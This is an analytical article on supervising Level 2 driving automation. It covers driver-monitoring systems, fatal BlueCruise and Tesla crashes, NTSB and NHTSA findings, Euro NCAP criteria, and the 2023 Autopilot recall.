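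The extra effort of intervening is a more likely reason for the delay than misplaced trust, which is unlikely because the drivers knew that the car would not brake for anyone. In manual driving, people can ease off the accelerator slightly when a pedestrian approaches the curb. Under automation, the drivers had to brake, steer or press a button, which switched the system off, and then switch it on again. The researchers had also asked them to keep it on as much as possible. Owners get no such instruction, but they too have a reason to avoid interrupting the trip for a pedestrian who will probably stop.

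Some of the difference may come from how the researchers measured reactions. They counted any steering movement of more than 2 degrees as a reaction, but manual drivers sometimes turn the wheel that far just to stay in their lane, so some manual reactions could look earlier than they were. This measure would not explain why drivers were also less likely to react under automation when a pedestrian walked toward the road and then stopped.

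This last result weakens the argument that supervising drivers make up for slow reactions by intervening early. Lee's participants acted early in manual driving, but with Level 2 they more often waited until the hazard was real. Experienced owners may still take over early at junctions they know to be difficult, but the experiment suggests that drivers' ordinary caution around pedestrians declines when the car controls the speed.

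### Do hands on the wheel help?

The evidence on holding the wheel looks contradictory. Pipkorn and colleagues found that requiring drivers to hold it made no difference, but Lee and colleagues cite a study by Hussain and colleagues in which drivers reacted faster to silent failures with their hands on the wheel.

The type of failure may explain the disagreement. When a car holds its lane perfectly but fails to brake for an obstacle, the driver cannot feel the failure through the wheel. Drivers in the Volvo test had to realize that the car would not avoid the object, and holding the wheel did not help them do that. In a sudden swerve, the wheel moves under the driver's hands, and the driver may resist before working out what is wrong. One Tesla user quoted in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* describes this happening when the car jerks the wheel, and says the driver's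 grip alone is enough to end the automation. Holding the wheel is therefore most useful for errors that leave the driver the least time to react.

How the system responds to the driver's grip also matters. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026), 24 people in a simulator overtook slower traffic at 50 km/h in a car that steered itself. On every automated drive, the automation failed without warning and the car headed for a motorcyclist. In one version, the driver and the automation shared the steering. In the other, the automation stopped steering as soon as the driver applied a small force to the wheel, and resumed after the driver let go.

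Drivers said resistance from the wheel reduced their sense of control, while gentle guidance in the direction they wanted to go increased it. The more the driver and the automation pushed against each other, the less drivers felt the car understood them. Shared steering also pushes toward the hazard when the automation is wrong. A good design would have to give way quickly in a conflict without switching off whenever someone rests a hand on the wheel. George and colleagues used deliberately simple versions of both designs and regard their results as preliminary.

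### When the intervention causes the crash

Drivers can also do harm by taking over. Liang and colleagues report that having very little time to take over can lead people to overreact, and Lee and colleagues cite a study in which drivers swerved harder after using automation than when driving manually. A hard swerve away from a stopped vehicle can put the car in the path of another one.

Drivers can also switch the automation off without meaning to, and if they do not notice, neither they nor the automation is steering. Another Tesla user in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* found it hard to move the wheel to prove that a hand was on it without accidentally disengaging Autopilot.

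A fatal crash in Katy, Texas, shows how much control an override gives the driver. On the evening of June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 with FSD (Supervised) engaged was traveling on a residential street with a 30 mph limit. The street ended at a junction where drivers had to turn. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver overrode the system by fully pressing the accelerator. The car went straight on at more than 70 mph and hit a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside.

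According to court records reported in ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026), the accelerator was fully pressed within six seconds, and the driver neither braked nor tried to turn away. He told investigators he had passed out. Tests found no sign of a seizure, stroke or heart attack, and no alcohol or street drugs. Investigators found that he had searched online for phrases such as "Tesla FSD too timid". Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter.

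*Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the preliminary findings support Tesla's argument that the driver's action caused the crash. The victim's family disagrees and has sued Tesla and the driver. They claim that the technology failed to detect the end of the road and stop (TTNews, 2026). The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

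On the evidence so far, this crash belongs with those caused by driver interventions, rather than those in which a driver failed to catch the network's error. The driver's input replaced the speed the car had set with a much more dangerous one. If he pressed the pedal because he found the car too slow, he misused the override. If he was unconscious, the car responded to the weight of his foot as if he had pressed the pedal deliberately.

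A manufacturer cannot simply remove the accelerator override, because a supervising driver sometimes needs to accelerate, for example when the car stops in the path of traffic. The manufacturer could limit the override when the pedal is fully down, the road is about to end and the driver is not steering. But this would work only if the system correctly detected the driver's mistake, and drivers need the override most when the system is wrong.

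## Driver monitoring: what it detects and what it misses

The driver monitoring system (DMS) is the last safeguard in the argument. It infers attention from signals that usually accompany supervision, such as force on the steering wheel or the direction of the eyes, because no sensor measures supervision directly. A driver can therefore produce the expected signal without supervising, and the signal is sometimes missing even when the driver is supervising.

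### Force on the steering wheel

The older method uses a sensor to measure torque, the twisting force on the steering wheel. If the sensor detects no torque from the driver for a set time, the system infers that the driver's hands are off the wheel and starts a series of warnings. In the hands-required mode of the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E, the first warning appears after 15 seconds, according to the NTSB's report on the two fatal BlueCruise crashes.

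Steering torque doesn't reliably show even whether the driver's hands are on the wheel. On a straight road, two hands resting evenly on the wheel may exert almost no twisting force, so a careful driver can get a warning. A weight hung from one side of the wheel exerts a steady force, which may prevent the warning even when the driver's hands are in their lap. The IIHS tests for this trick when it rates partial automation.

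Drivers can satisfy a system that monitors steering torque by touching the wheel only now and then. The first fatal partial-automation crash that the NTSB investigated involved a Tesla in Williston, Florida, in 2016. Autopilot steered for 37 minutes of that trip, and the system registered torque from the driver for a total of 25 seconds, about 1% of that time. The NTSB later urged six carmakers whose systems relied on torque alone to find a better measure of driver engagement.

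Even a perfect hands-on sensor would reveal nothing about the eyes.

### A camera on the driver's face

BlueCruise's camera sits on top of the steering column and points at the driver's face. Software uses the image to estimate which way the head and eyes are turned, then assigns the gaze to a zone, such as the windshield, the instrument panel, the center screen, a side window or the footwell. Only looking at the windshield counts as attentive. If the gaze stays elsewhere for five continuous seconds, the system classifies the driver as distracted. At 80 mph, the top speed of hands-free mode, the car covers about 179 meters in that time.

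The alerts then escalate. A driver looking at the instrument panel gets a message there and a chime three seconds later, while a driver looking anywhere else gets both at once. If the driver still doesn't look at the road, the car adds a continuous sound and an alert the driver can feel. Finally, it brakes to about 6 mph, or to a complete stop if it can't detect the lane lines. Some makers also lock the feature for drivers who keep ignoring alerts. Tesla tightened its monitoring under the 2023 recall.

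In hands-free mode, the driver has to apply torque to the steering wheel to switch the system on, but after that the camera is the only check. The NTSB gives the maximum error of Ford's gaze tracking as 4.1 degrees, which is accurate enough to distinguish the windshield from the center screen. At 100 meters, however, that error spans about seven meters, or two highway lanes, so the camera cannot establish whether a driver is looking at a stopped car or at the empty lane beside it.

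Ford designed the camera system to detect distraction, not drowsiness or intoxication. A separate feature checks for drowsiness based on how the driver steers, so it doesn't work when BlueCruise is steering. The car therefore has no drowsiness check while the driver is doing the kind of monotonous watching that makes people tired.

Driver monitoring misses a driver whose mind is elsewhere as long as their eyes point forward. Drivers like this crashed in the Volvo test-track experiments while looking straight at the obstacle.

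### San Antonio: glances that reset the timer

On the evening of February 24, 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving a Ford home to Houston on Interstate 10 with BlueCruise in hands-free mode, following directions on the center screen to a charging station. A Honda CR-V had stopped in the center lane. The NTSB could not establish why, but the Honda's driver was heavily intoxicated. The road was straight, lit and nearly empty, and the Honda was in view for 1,300 feet, about 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. A driver farther ahead saw it and changed lanes. The Ford hit the Honda at 74.7 mph, killing the Honda's driver.

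The monitor had issued two alerts, at 29 and 8 seconds before impact, each after the driver had looked away for at least five seconds. At the second alert, the Ford was about 267 meters from the Honda. With the hard braking assumed in the earlier stopped-car example, even a driver who took 5.5 seconds to react would have had just enough room to stop. The alert did not escalate, so the Ford driver evidently looked up, but he did not brake.

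During the last five seconds, the driver looked at the center screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and at the road after each, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. Each look at the road reset Ford's five-second timer, which requires a forward glance of only 0.2 seconds. The system rated him attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence.

All three looks at the screen stayed within the two-second maximum that NHTSA's guidelines for in-car displays recommend for a single glance. The danger came from the total time he spent looking away, which the NTSB calculates as 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. That seems slightly too high, because most of the looking away that triggered the first alert must have happened before those 30 seconds began. The known glances within the 30 seconds add up to about 10 to 13 seconds. The true total could be higher, because shorter looks away that triggered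 no alert would not appear in the data.

People can spot a road hazard in under half a second, but mainly when they expect one. The NTSB cites two laboratory studies in which people watched brief clips of road scenes. When half of the scenes contained a hazard, younger viewers needed about 0.25 seconds to reach 80% accuracy and older viewers needed about 0.45 seconds. When only 1% of the scenes contained one, viewers missed 57% of sudden, obvious hazards. A stopped car on an open highway is much rarer than one scene in 100, and the driver's last three glances at the road each lasted 0.4 seconds or less.

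The driver told Ford's staff that he had definitely been paying attention to the road. He may well have believed it, since he had been looking up every second or two.

### Philadelphia: a phone in line with the road

Shortly after three in the morning on March 3, 2024, a 23-year-old woman was driving a Ford on Interstate 95 in Pennsylvania with hands-free BlueCruise on. She was going about 72 mph through a work zone with a 45 mph limit. The NTSB estimates her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per deciliter, roughly twice the level at which state law presumes impairment. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra and killed the drivers of both stopped cars, one of whom was standing on the road while the other was getting out of a car.

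The monitor had issued one alert, 26 seconds before the crash, and three seconds later it detected the driver's eyes on the road. For the final five seconds, it recorded her gaze as on the windshield and rated her attentive with high confidence. But the only photograph the system stored, taken two seconds before impact, shows her facing forward with both eyes open, her forearms on the steering wheel, and her left hand holding what looks like a phone at the top of the wheel.

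Investigators tested whether the monitor could have missed a phone there. In a stationary Mach-E at a Ford facility, a man adopted the same posture and looked at a series of marked points while they noted the zone the software assigned to each look. Without a phone, the software placed a look at the top of the steering wheel in the instrument zone, which counts as off the road. When he looked at a phone held in that position, upright or sideways, the software assigned the look to the windshield every time. The phone presumably raised his line of sight just far enough. The camera could not capture the phone because it faces the driver from the steering column, and the phone was above and in front of it.

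The test shows only that she could have used a phone without getting an alert. Phone records show no call or text at the moment of the crash, but investigators could not check for use of other apps because they never got access to the phone. A driver that drunk might have failed to react even with an unobstructed view. Either explanation exposes a gap in the monitor, because it can miss phone use and Ford did not design it to detect intoxication.

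The driver's speed left her less room for error. The stopped cars could have been visible from up to 160 meters away, though another car that swerved around them at the last moment may have blocked her view for part of that distance. If she had braked hard after 2.5 seconds, she would have needed about 151 meters to stop from 71 mph, but only 79 meters from 45 mph.

Dnistran reports in *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* that, according to Ford, drivers have covered a billion hands-free miles with BlueCruise. Two crashes can reveal ways the monitor fails, but not how often it fails.

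### How long a driver may look away

Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, sets stricter criteria than Ford did. For a top rating, it requires eye tracking and an alert when the driver looks away for more than three seconds. The monitor must also detect repeated short glances away from the road that add up to 10 seconds within any 30-second period. That count resets only when the driver looks at the road for two seconds.

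Under these rules, a driver can look away repeatedly without ever getting an alert. With the BlueCruise version involved in the two crashes, a driver could look away for almost five seconds, glance at the road for 0.2 seconds, and look away again. Under Euro NCAP's criteria, a driver could look away for just under three seconds, watch the road for two, and repeat.

| | BlueCruise in the 2024 crashes | Euro NCAP criteria |
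|---|---|---|
| Alert after one long look away | 5 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Alert for repeated short looks away | None | 10 seconds within 30 |
| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Most time off the road without an alert | About 96% | About 60% |

Few people would drive at either limit for long, but the last row shows that a driver can satisfy the monitor while falling far short of continuous supervision. The European criteria are a large improvement mainly because they ensure the driver looks properly at the road, which gives them a reasonable chance of noticing a stopped car.

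It is less clear that these rules would have prevented the San Antonio crash. The three-second limit would have triggered the second alert at least two seconds earlier, but the driver already had time to stop when he received it. The effect of the 10-second rule depends on what he did between the recorded glances. If he never looked at the road for two full seconds after the first alert, the count would have reached 10 seconds by the second alert. If he did, his known glances would have triggered another warning less than three seconds before impact, or not at all.

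Whether an alert limit is short enough also depends on how much time a failure leaves the driver. In the earlier stopped-car example, a driver who brakes after 2.5 seconds needs 4.9 seconds in all, or 7.9 seconds if the driver looks away for three seconds just as the stopped car comes into view. In the example of the sudden swerve toward a cyclist, even an ordinary glance at the speedometer could be too long, so no practical alert rule can protect against that kind of error.

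Euro NCAP also requires the monitor to detect phone use, including a phone held at the sides of the steering wheel, just below the view through the windshield. A system that passes this test might still miss a phone held slightly higher, because the Philadelphia problem arose when the phone was high enough to line up with the road. A camera mounted higher in the cabin could capture the phone itself, so that software could detect it directly instead of relying on the direction of the driver's eyes.

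In the United States, the IIHS and the product-testing organization Consumer Reports rate Level 2 systems. The IIHS protocol, published in March 2024, covers the accuracy of eye and head tracking, objects in the driver's hands, and attempts to fool the hands-on check. The two organizations disagree about some cars, though both rated BlueCruise favorably compared with its competitors. A system can therefore earn a good rating by being better than the others, even if it doesn't reliably detect inattention.

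Neither organization tests how adaptive cruise control responds to a stationary vehicle, the limitation both drivers failed to make up for. Euro NCAP added such a test in 2024, at speeds up to 81 mph.

### Whether alerts make drivers supervise

Alerts get people to look up. Both BlueCruise drivers did so within seconds. Shortening long glances probably also prevents some crashes. In a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens that the NTSB cites, a hazard appeared about 2.5 seconds ahead of the car just after the driver looked back at the road. Drivers who had looked away for more than 1.6 seconds took an average of two seconds to respond and crashed more often. Those who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds took 1.5 seconds, and none crashed.

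But these people were driving manually, so they had no reason to wait for the car to brake. In the Volvo experiments, which tested supervising drivers, reminders did not prevent the crashes. An alert can correct where a driver is looking much more easily than it can change what the driver expects the car to do.

Frequent alerts may also lose their meaning. Mueller and others (2025) studied everyday driving with Level 2 systems that use steering torque to check for hands on the wheel. According to the NTSB's summary, drivers received an initial hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average, or about once every three minutes at 60 mph. If the system made one dangerous error per 10,000 miles, a driver would get about 3,100 of these warnings per error. Almost none would coincide with an error, so drivers would mostly learn to treat the warning as a reminder to touch the wheel.

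The figure does not distinguish drivers who had let go of the wheel from those whose grip was too light to detect. But if many of the warnings were false, drivers would have even less reason to take them seriously.

Drivers can also adapt to the monitor. First-time Autopilot users in an earlier IIHS study learned the timing of its reminders. The NTSB thinks the Philadelphia driver probably held her phone where she did to avoid alerts, though investigators never interviewed her, so her motive is a guess. But a driver who hears a chime when looking down at a phone and none when holding it higher can easily learn to hold it higher. Drivers can adapt to a stricter monitor in the same way if it leaves any easy way to avoid alerts.

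A DMS is most useful when the driver has stopped responding. If someone falls asleep with their head down, the escalating alerts may wake them, and if they don't, the car slows down. A car without monitoring would keep going. But this kind of failure is obvious and lasts for many seconds, while most of the lapses described so far are shorter or less visible.

### What the NTSB recommended

The NTSB concluded that both drivers relied too much on the automation and that Ford's monitor did not effectively prevent distraction. It recommended that Ford change the monitor in its new vehicles to add up short glances over a longer period, distinguish between looking at the road and looking at an object in front of it, and time alerts to minimize how long the driver looks away from the road. It asked NHTSA to require the same of every new car with Level 2 automation.

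The NTSB's other recommendations to Ford aim to reduce the harm when monitoring fails. Drivers can turn off AEB while BlueCruise is running. Neither driver had turned it off, but the NTSB wants Ford to require AEB whenever BlueCruise is on. In Philadelphia, the car's sensors did not register the stopped Elantra until 0.4 seconds before impact, and then with the lowest possible confidence, when AEB required the highest.

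The NTSB also wants tighter control of speed. Ford offers cruise control that adjusts to posted speed limits, but BlueCruise works without it, and drivers can set it to exceed the limit by up to 20 mph. The car in Philadelphia was going faster than the 65 mph this feature would have allowed in a 45 mph zone, so either the feature was off or the car had not detected the signs. Even 65 mph would have been far too fast for that work zone. Hands-free mode remains available in work zones unless the lanes close or become too narrow.

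Better automatic emergency braking (AEB) may eventually do more than better monitoring to prevent crashes like these or make them less severe. A federal rule issued in 2024 requires AEB on nearly all new light vehicles from September 2029. The system must avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, including at night, and must at least activate at speeds up to about 90 mph. The NTSB calculates that a car traveling at 74 mph would hit a stopped vehicle at about 39 mph if its AEB engaged at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph. By one estimate it cites, the lower impact speed would cut the risk of a serious or fatal injury from about 76% to less than 1%. But the rule sets no minimum speed reduction for cars traveling above 62 mph, so a compliant car could still hit at much more than 39 mph.

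This would increase the AEB share in the formula for the total crash rate. It would help with stopped cars, but not with a car that turns into the wrong lane or runs a red light with nothing yet in front of it.

The NTSB considers monitoring only part of the solution. It asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines on designs that keep drivers involved and on maximum speeds that match what the safety systems can handle. It cites an IIHS survey in which 12% to 52% of owners, depending on the manufacturer, were comfortable treating their Level 2 system as self-driving. Differences that large suggest that design and marketing affect how drivers see their role, although brands may also attract different kinds of drivers.

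Funk (2026) reports in *Why hands-free systems in self-driving cars aren’t actually safer* that Ford promised to take the recommendations "under serious consideration." At the NTSB's hearing, its chair, Jennifer Homendy, showed a Ford commercial in which a mother in the driver's seat pretends to conduct an orchestra with her eyes closed. The commercial undercuts the owner's manual, which tells drivers to keep their eyes on the road at all times.

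On December 3, 2026, Ford announced a second generation of BlueCruise, which will arrive in 2027 on an electric pickup called the Fathom. According to Levin's *Ford's Next-Generation Hands-Free System Aims To Take On Tesla FSD*, the system uses a driving model trained on real-world data and handles interchanges and merges from on-ramp to off-ramp. Ford plans to extend it to whole routes within a few years. Drivers will have to supervise more kinds of maneuver, but the article mentions no changes to driver monitoring.

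NHTSA has also investigated BlueCruise. When the investigation moved to a more detailed stage in January 2025, NHTSA had identified 32 crashes and 2,004 other reports. These totals are not a count of monitoring failures, because they cover both the Ford models under investigation and similar vehicles used for comparison.

### What the law requires

Since 2024, the European Union has required new car models to have systems that warn distracted drivers, and it extended the requirement to all new cars in July 2026. According to the NTSB, these systems must monitor the driver's gaze and issue warnings during both manual driving and partial automation. Euro NCAP's additional criteria are voluntary, but carmakers must meet them to earn a top rating.

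The United States has no federal performance standard for driver monitoring. According to Funk, NTSB vice chair Michael Graham told the hearing that systems can therefore vary greatly between carmakers. No federal rule sets how long the driver of a Level 2 car may look away before an alert, or how long the driver must look at the road to reset the timer.

In 2020, the NTSB urged NHTSA and SAE International to develop a driver monitoring standard together. NHTSA told investigators in 2025 that SAE had shown no interest in taking part, but that the agency had enough expertise to write the standard alone. NHTSA presented initial research results that November. In March 2026, the NTSB replaced its 2020 request with the more specific one that followed the BlueCruise crashes.

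NHTSA also missed a November 2024 deadline, set by Congress in 2021, for a final rule requiring technology to prevent impaired driving in all new passenger cars. In its published plans, the agency expected to finish analyzing public comments by November 2026 and gave no date for a proposed rule. Such technology could have addressed the Philadelphia driver's intoxication before the car had to monitor her gaze.

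## The 2023 Autopilot recall and the dispute over driver misuse

In December 2023, Tesla recalled nearly all of its cars on US roads because their controls might not prevent drivers from misusing Autopilot. By then, two federal agencies had spent seven years investigating crashes in which the driver was not supervising the system, and they had not always agreed on whether the car was also at fault.

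### Williston and Mountain View

On May 7, 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit a truck that was turning left across a highway near Williston, Florida, and the car's driver died. On that trip, the car registered steering torque for only 25 seconds in 37 minutes. From the vehicles' speeds and simulations of the truck's path, investigators calculated that the driver had at least 10.4 seconds to see the truck and avoid it. He neither braked nor steered. His last input was to set the cruising speed to 74 mph, 1 minute 51 seconds before the crash.

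The monitoring system had worked as Tesla designed it. According to the NTSB's crash report, the car warned the driver to hold the wheel seven times, with a chime six of those times. He always responded before the second, louder chime, and each response restarted the sequence. Above 45 mph, the first warning came only after the system had detected no torque on the wheel for one to five minutes, so he could go nearly six minutes without registering any torque and still comply with every alert.

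In its manual, Tesla told owners to use Autosteer, the steering half of Autopilot, only on highways with entry and exit ramps. The road near Williston had ordinary intersections, but the software would have let the car travel at up to 90 mph there.

After investigating, NHTSA said in January 2017 that the car's Autopilot software had no safety defects, according to The Truth About Cars' *Tesla's Autopilot Alerted Driver to Retake Wheel Seven Times* (2017). The NTSB, which investigates crashes but cannot order recalls, reached its findings that September. Its report, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems*, blamed the truck driver for failing to yield and the car's driver for inattention, but added that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting him disengage for so long. Ensar Becic of the NTSB called steering torque "a poor surrogate for monitoring driving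 engagement", the Los Angeles Times (2017) reported. Tesla had already shortened the delay before the first highway warning to two or three minutes.

On March 23, 2018, a Model X on Autopilot in Mountain View, California, steered out of its lane into the paved wedge between the highway and an exit ramp. It hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph, killing its driver, Walter Huang. NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* attributed the crash to Autopilot's limitations and to Huang, who relied on it too much and was probably distracted by a game on his phone. It also found that Tesla's ineffective driver monitoring had made his inattention easier.

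Huang had caught this error before and had told relatives that it had happened several times in the same place, according to The Nation Thailand's *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says*. Defenders of supervised driving reasonably expect drivers to take extra care at spots where the car has gone wrong. Huang had more reason to do so than most drivers, but he still died in the crash.

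The NTSB did not excuse Huang. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that a driver using Autopilot can't read, text or play video games, as quoted in ABC7 News' *Driver in 2018 fatal Mountain View Tesla crash was playing video game* (2020). But the board also expected misuse to continue unless Tesla added safeguards, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tesla's Autopilot failed distracted driver, report says*. The NTSB had sent recommendations to six carmakers in 2017, and Sumwalt said only Tesla had failed to respond, WHDH reported.

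### What NHTSA found in 956 crashes

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot again in August 2021, after eleven incidents involving Teslas using it and stationary emergency vehicles. In June 2022, it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis (EA22002). It had found that, in the incidents with video, the emergency scene would have been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. Carrier Management (2022) reported that Autopilot stopped controlling the car, on average, less than one second before impact, which is too late for a driver to do much.

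The investigators then reviewed 956 crashes reported by the end of August 2023 in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been in use. They assessed 446 crashes from 2018 to August 2022 in detail, using onboard video, data logs and other records. The other 510 came from reports that carmakers must file with NHTSA about crashes involving driving automation. For these, the investigators relied mainly on Tesla's accounts and had video and logs for only some. The table combines both groups, using the counts in NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024).

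| How NHTSA classified the crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver switched off the steering by accident | 111 | 0 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Too little information | 131 | 4 |
| Autopilot not fully on, or crash unrelated | 81 | 7 |
| Beta version of FSD in use | 75 | 1 |
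| Other | 37 | 0 |

NHTSA based its findings on the 467 crashes in the first three rows. More than half of the fatal crashes were not among those 467, so the full list of 29 is not a count of deaths that Autopilot caused.

Frontal crashes are the clearest test of supervision. Of the 143 in the detailed group, 109 had enough data to measure how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. It was visible for at least ten seconds in 19 crashes, for five to ten seconds in 40, for two to five in 42, and for less than two in 8. In the earlier example of approaching a stopped car at 75 mph, a driver who takes 2.5 seconds to act needs 4.9 seconds of warning to stop in time. By that standard, braking alone could have prevented the 59 crashes in which the hazard was visible for five seconds or more. In many of the others, a driver might only have reduced the impact, which NHTSA acknowledges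 for the fastest cases.

Most drivers reacted very late or not at all. In 135 incidents with usable data, 82% of drivers braked in the last second before impact or not at all, and 78% steered that late or not at all. At least 60% therefore neither braked nor steered before the last second.

NHTSA's sample leaves out every hazard that a driver or the car dealt with, so these figures do not give a miss rate. Late reactions also do not prove that a driver was looking away, since some drivers in Volvo's test-track experiments hit an obstacle they were watching. NHTSA infers that the drivers were not engaged enough. That seems right for someone who does nothing for ten seconds, but stricter checks on hands and eyes would not necessarily have helped every driver. The agency also found that these drivers had crashed despite meeting Tesla's monitoring criteria.

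In one of the other two categories, the driver turned the wheel hard enough to cancel Autosteer. Before the recall, cruise control stayed on when this happened, so the car held its speed with nobody steering. Of the 55 such crashes in the detailed group, 43 happened less than five seconds after the override. In the other category, the car lost grip. It usually left its lane almost at once, and even an alert driver might not have recovered it. For those crashes, the more useful safeguard would have been to keep drivers from using Autopilot on slippery roads, which Tesla advised against but did not prevent.

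The investigators also compared Autopilot with other makers' Level 2 systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier" because Autopilot's driver monitoring was too weak for how much of the driving it did. Autopilot resisted drivers who tried to steer and switched Autosteer off when they persisted, whereas the other systems paused lane centering and then resumed it. NHTSA criticized the name "Autopilot" because it suggests the driver is not in control.

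NHTSA's closing summary, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. It identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse appeared to play a role. In one fatal frontal crash in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, a Model Y hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across a highway. The circumstances were much like those of the Williston crash seven years earlier.

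### The recall and its remedy

After two months of meetings with NHTSA, Tesla filed recall 23V838 on December 12, 2023. It covered 2,031,220 cars, and Tesla estimated that all of them had the defect. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), the defect is that in certain circumstances, the prominence and scope of Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". The report says the driver may be unprepared to intervene, may not realize that Autosteer is off, or may not recognize conditions in which it works less well. These three problems correspond closely to NHTSA's three crash categories.

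In the same filing, Tesla wrote that the driver is the operator of the car, is responsible for its movement, and must keep their hands on the wheel at all times. It also said it was recalling the cars to resolve the investigation, "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". NHTSA later described its findings as aligned with Tesla's conclusion. The filing's description of the defect does match those findings, but Tesla never accepted the agency's reasoning.

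Tesla delivered the remedy as a software update. NHTSA divides the remedy into five parts in a letter to the company, *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024).

| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| Drivers do not notice that they have switched off the steering | An optional setting turns on steering and cruise control with one pull of the stalk. Overriding the steering then cancels both, so the car slows noticeably |
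| Drivers can use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention requirements on the approach to traffic controls |
| Drivers disengage right after switching Autopilot on | Closer monitoring in the first moments |
| Drivers disengage later | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shutoffs, depending on whether a cabin camera is available |
| Drivers overlook the alerts | Larger text, placed higher on the screen (Model 3 and Model Y only) |

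These changes were meant to lower the driver's miss rate in the safety formula and did not affect the error rate. They did not make the car better at detecting a crossing truck, and drivers could still turn on Autopilot in places where, according to the manual, they should not.

At the time, Tesla justified letting drivers choose when to use Autopilot by saying that the data "strongly indicates our customers are far safer by having the choice", as quoted in EV inFocus' *Timetable for more affordable Tesla slips further*. If driving with Autopilot is safer than driving without it, a restriction that sends people back to manual driving could lead to more deaths. The argument depends on Tesla's crash statistics, which compare different kinds of driving.

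By the end of 2025, Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the recalled cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This figure includes cars whose owners never switched on the optional setting.

### Why NHTSA questioned the remedy

On April 25, 2024, the day it closed EA22002, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, RQ24009, into whether the remedy was adequate. It gave its reasons in *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) and explained them in more detail in a letter to Tesla that May.

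Cars that had received the recall remedy kept crashing in the same ways as before. NHTSA counted 20 such crashes, none with a reported injury. Nine were frontal collisions, six happened when the car lost grip, and five happened when the driver accidentally overrode the system.

Twenty crashes in four and a half months is about four or five a month. NHTSA's supplemental analysis had found 216 crashes of these three types in the year or so before September 2023, or about 17 a month. The counts are not comparable, so the lower rate is not good evidence of a large improvement. The 20 come from a preliminary analysis, some cars received the update weeks or months after others, and more reports may have arrived later. A fair comparison would need the miles driven on Autopilot with and without the remedy, which NHTSA asked Tesla to supply week by week.

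The agency's own tests cast more doubt on the remedy. When its engineers obscured the cabin camera, they found no difference in when the warnings began between cars with the remedy and cars without it. A driver who covered the camera, or whose car had none, might therefore get the first warning no sooner than before the recall.

The first part of the remedy was also optional. Owners of cars already on the road had to find the single-pull setting in a menu and switch it on, and they could switch it off again, even while driving. The setting addresses mode confusion, in which people think the car is steering when it isn't. Someone with that problem is unlikely to know they need the setting, so making it optional leaves out many of the people it is meant to help.

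Tesla had also changed the sensitivity of the closer monitoring that follows activation and the period over which that monitoring samples the driver's behavior. It had released separate updates to reduce crashes on wet roads and in high-speed turn lanes without including them in the recall, and NHTSA wanted to know why. The distinction matters because a recall legally acknowledges a safety defect that the manufacturer must remedy, while an ordinary update is voluntary.

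NHTSA appears not to have published a closing decision by early December 2026, more than two and a half years after it opened the query.

### The same questions about FSD

RQ24009 does not cover FSD, which has since become Tesla's main Level 2 product. FSD's monitoring has in some ways become less strict since the recall. Tesla's 2023 filing stressed keeping hands on the wheel at all times, but FSD now monitors drivers mainly by camera. In December 2025, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the latest version would let drivers text, depending on the surrounding traffic. Most US states ban texting while driving.

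NHTSA's two open investigations of FSD concern whether a driver's attention would have been enough to prevent harm more than whether drivers were paying attention. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) opened the inquiry into cars that ran red lights or entered opposing lanes. It lists 58 reports, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries and no deaths. In six of the crashes, a Tesla ran a red light and hit other vehicles, in at least some cases after first stopping completely.

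When a car stops at a red light, the driver can see that it detected the signal or something else that made it stop, and so has reason to relax. If the car then moves off while the light is still red, the driver has only until it reaches cross traffic to intervene. Several such incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem there. A fault that recurs in one place is easier to fix than a random one, but drivers elsewhere could not have known about it.

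Some of the lane-change reports describe a car crossing into oncoming traffic, giving the driver little notice or opportunity to intervene. The investigators are therefore examining whether some of FSD's unexpected actions "forestall the driver's supervision". In December 2025, NHTSA asked Tesla for more data in its *Information Request ID PE25012-01*. Many of the 58 reports are complaints from owners, who have a reason to blame the car, so the vehicle logs should be more reliable than the drivers' recollections.

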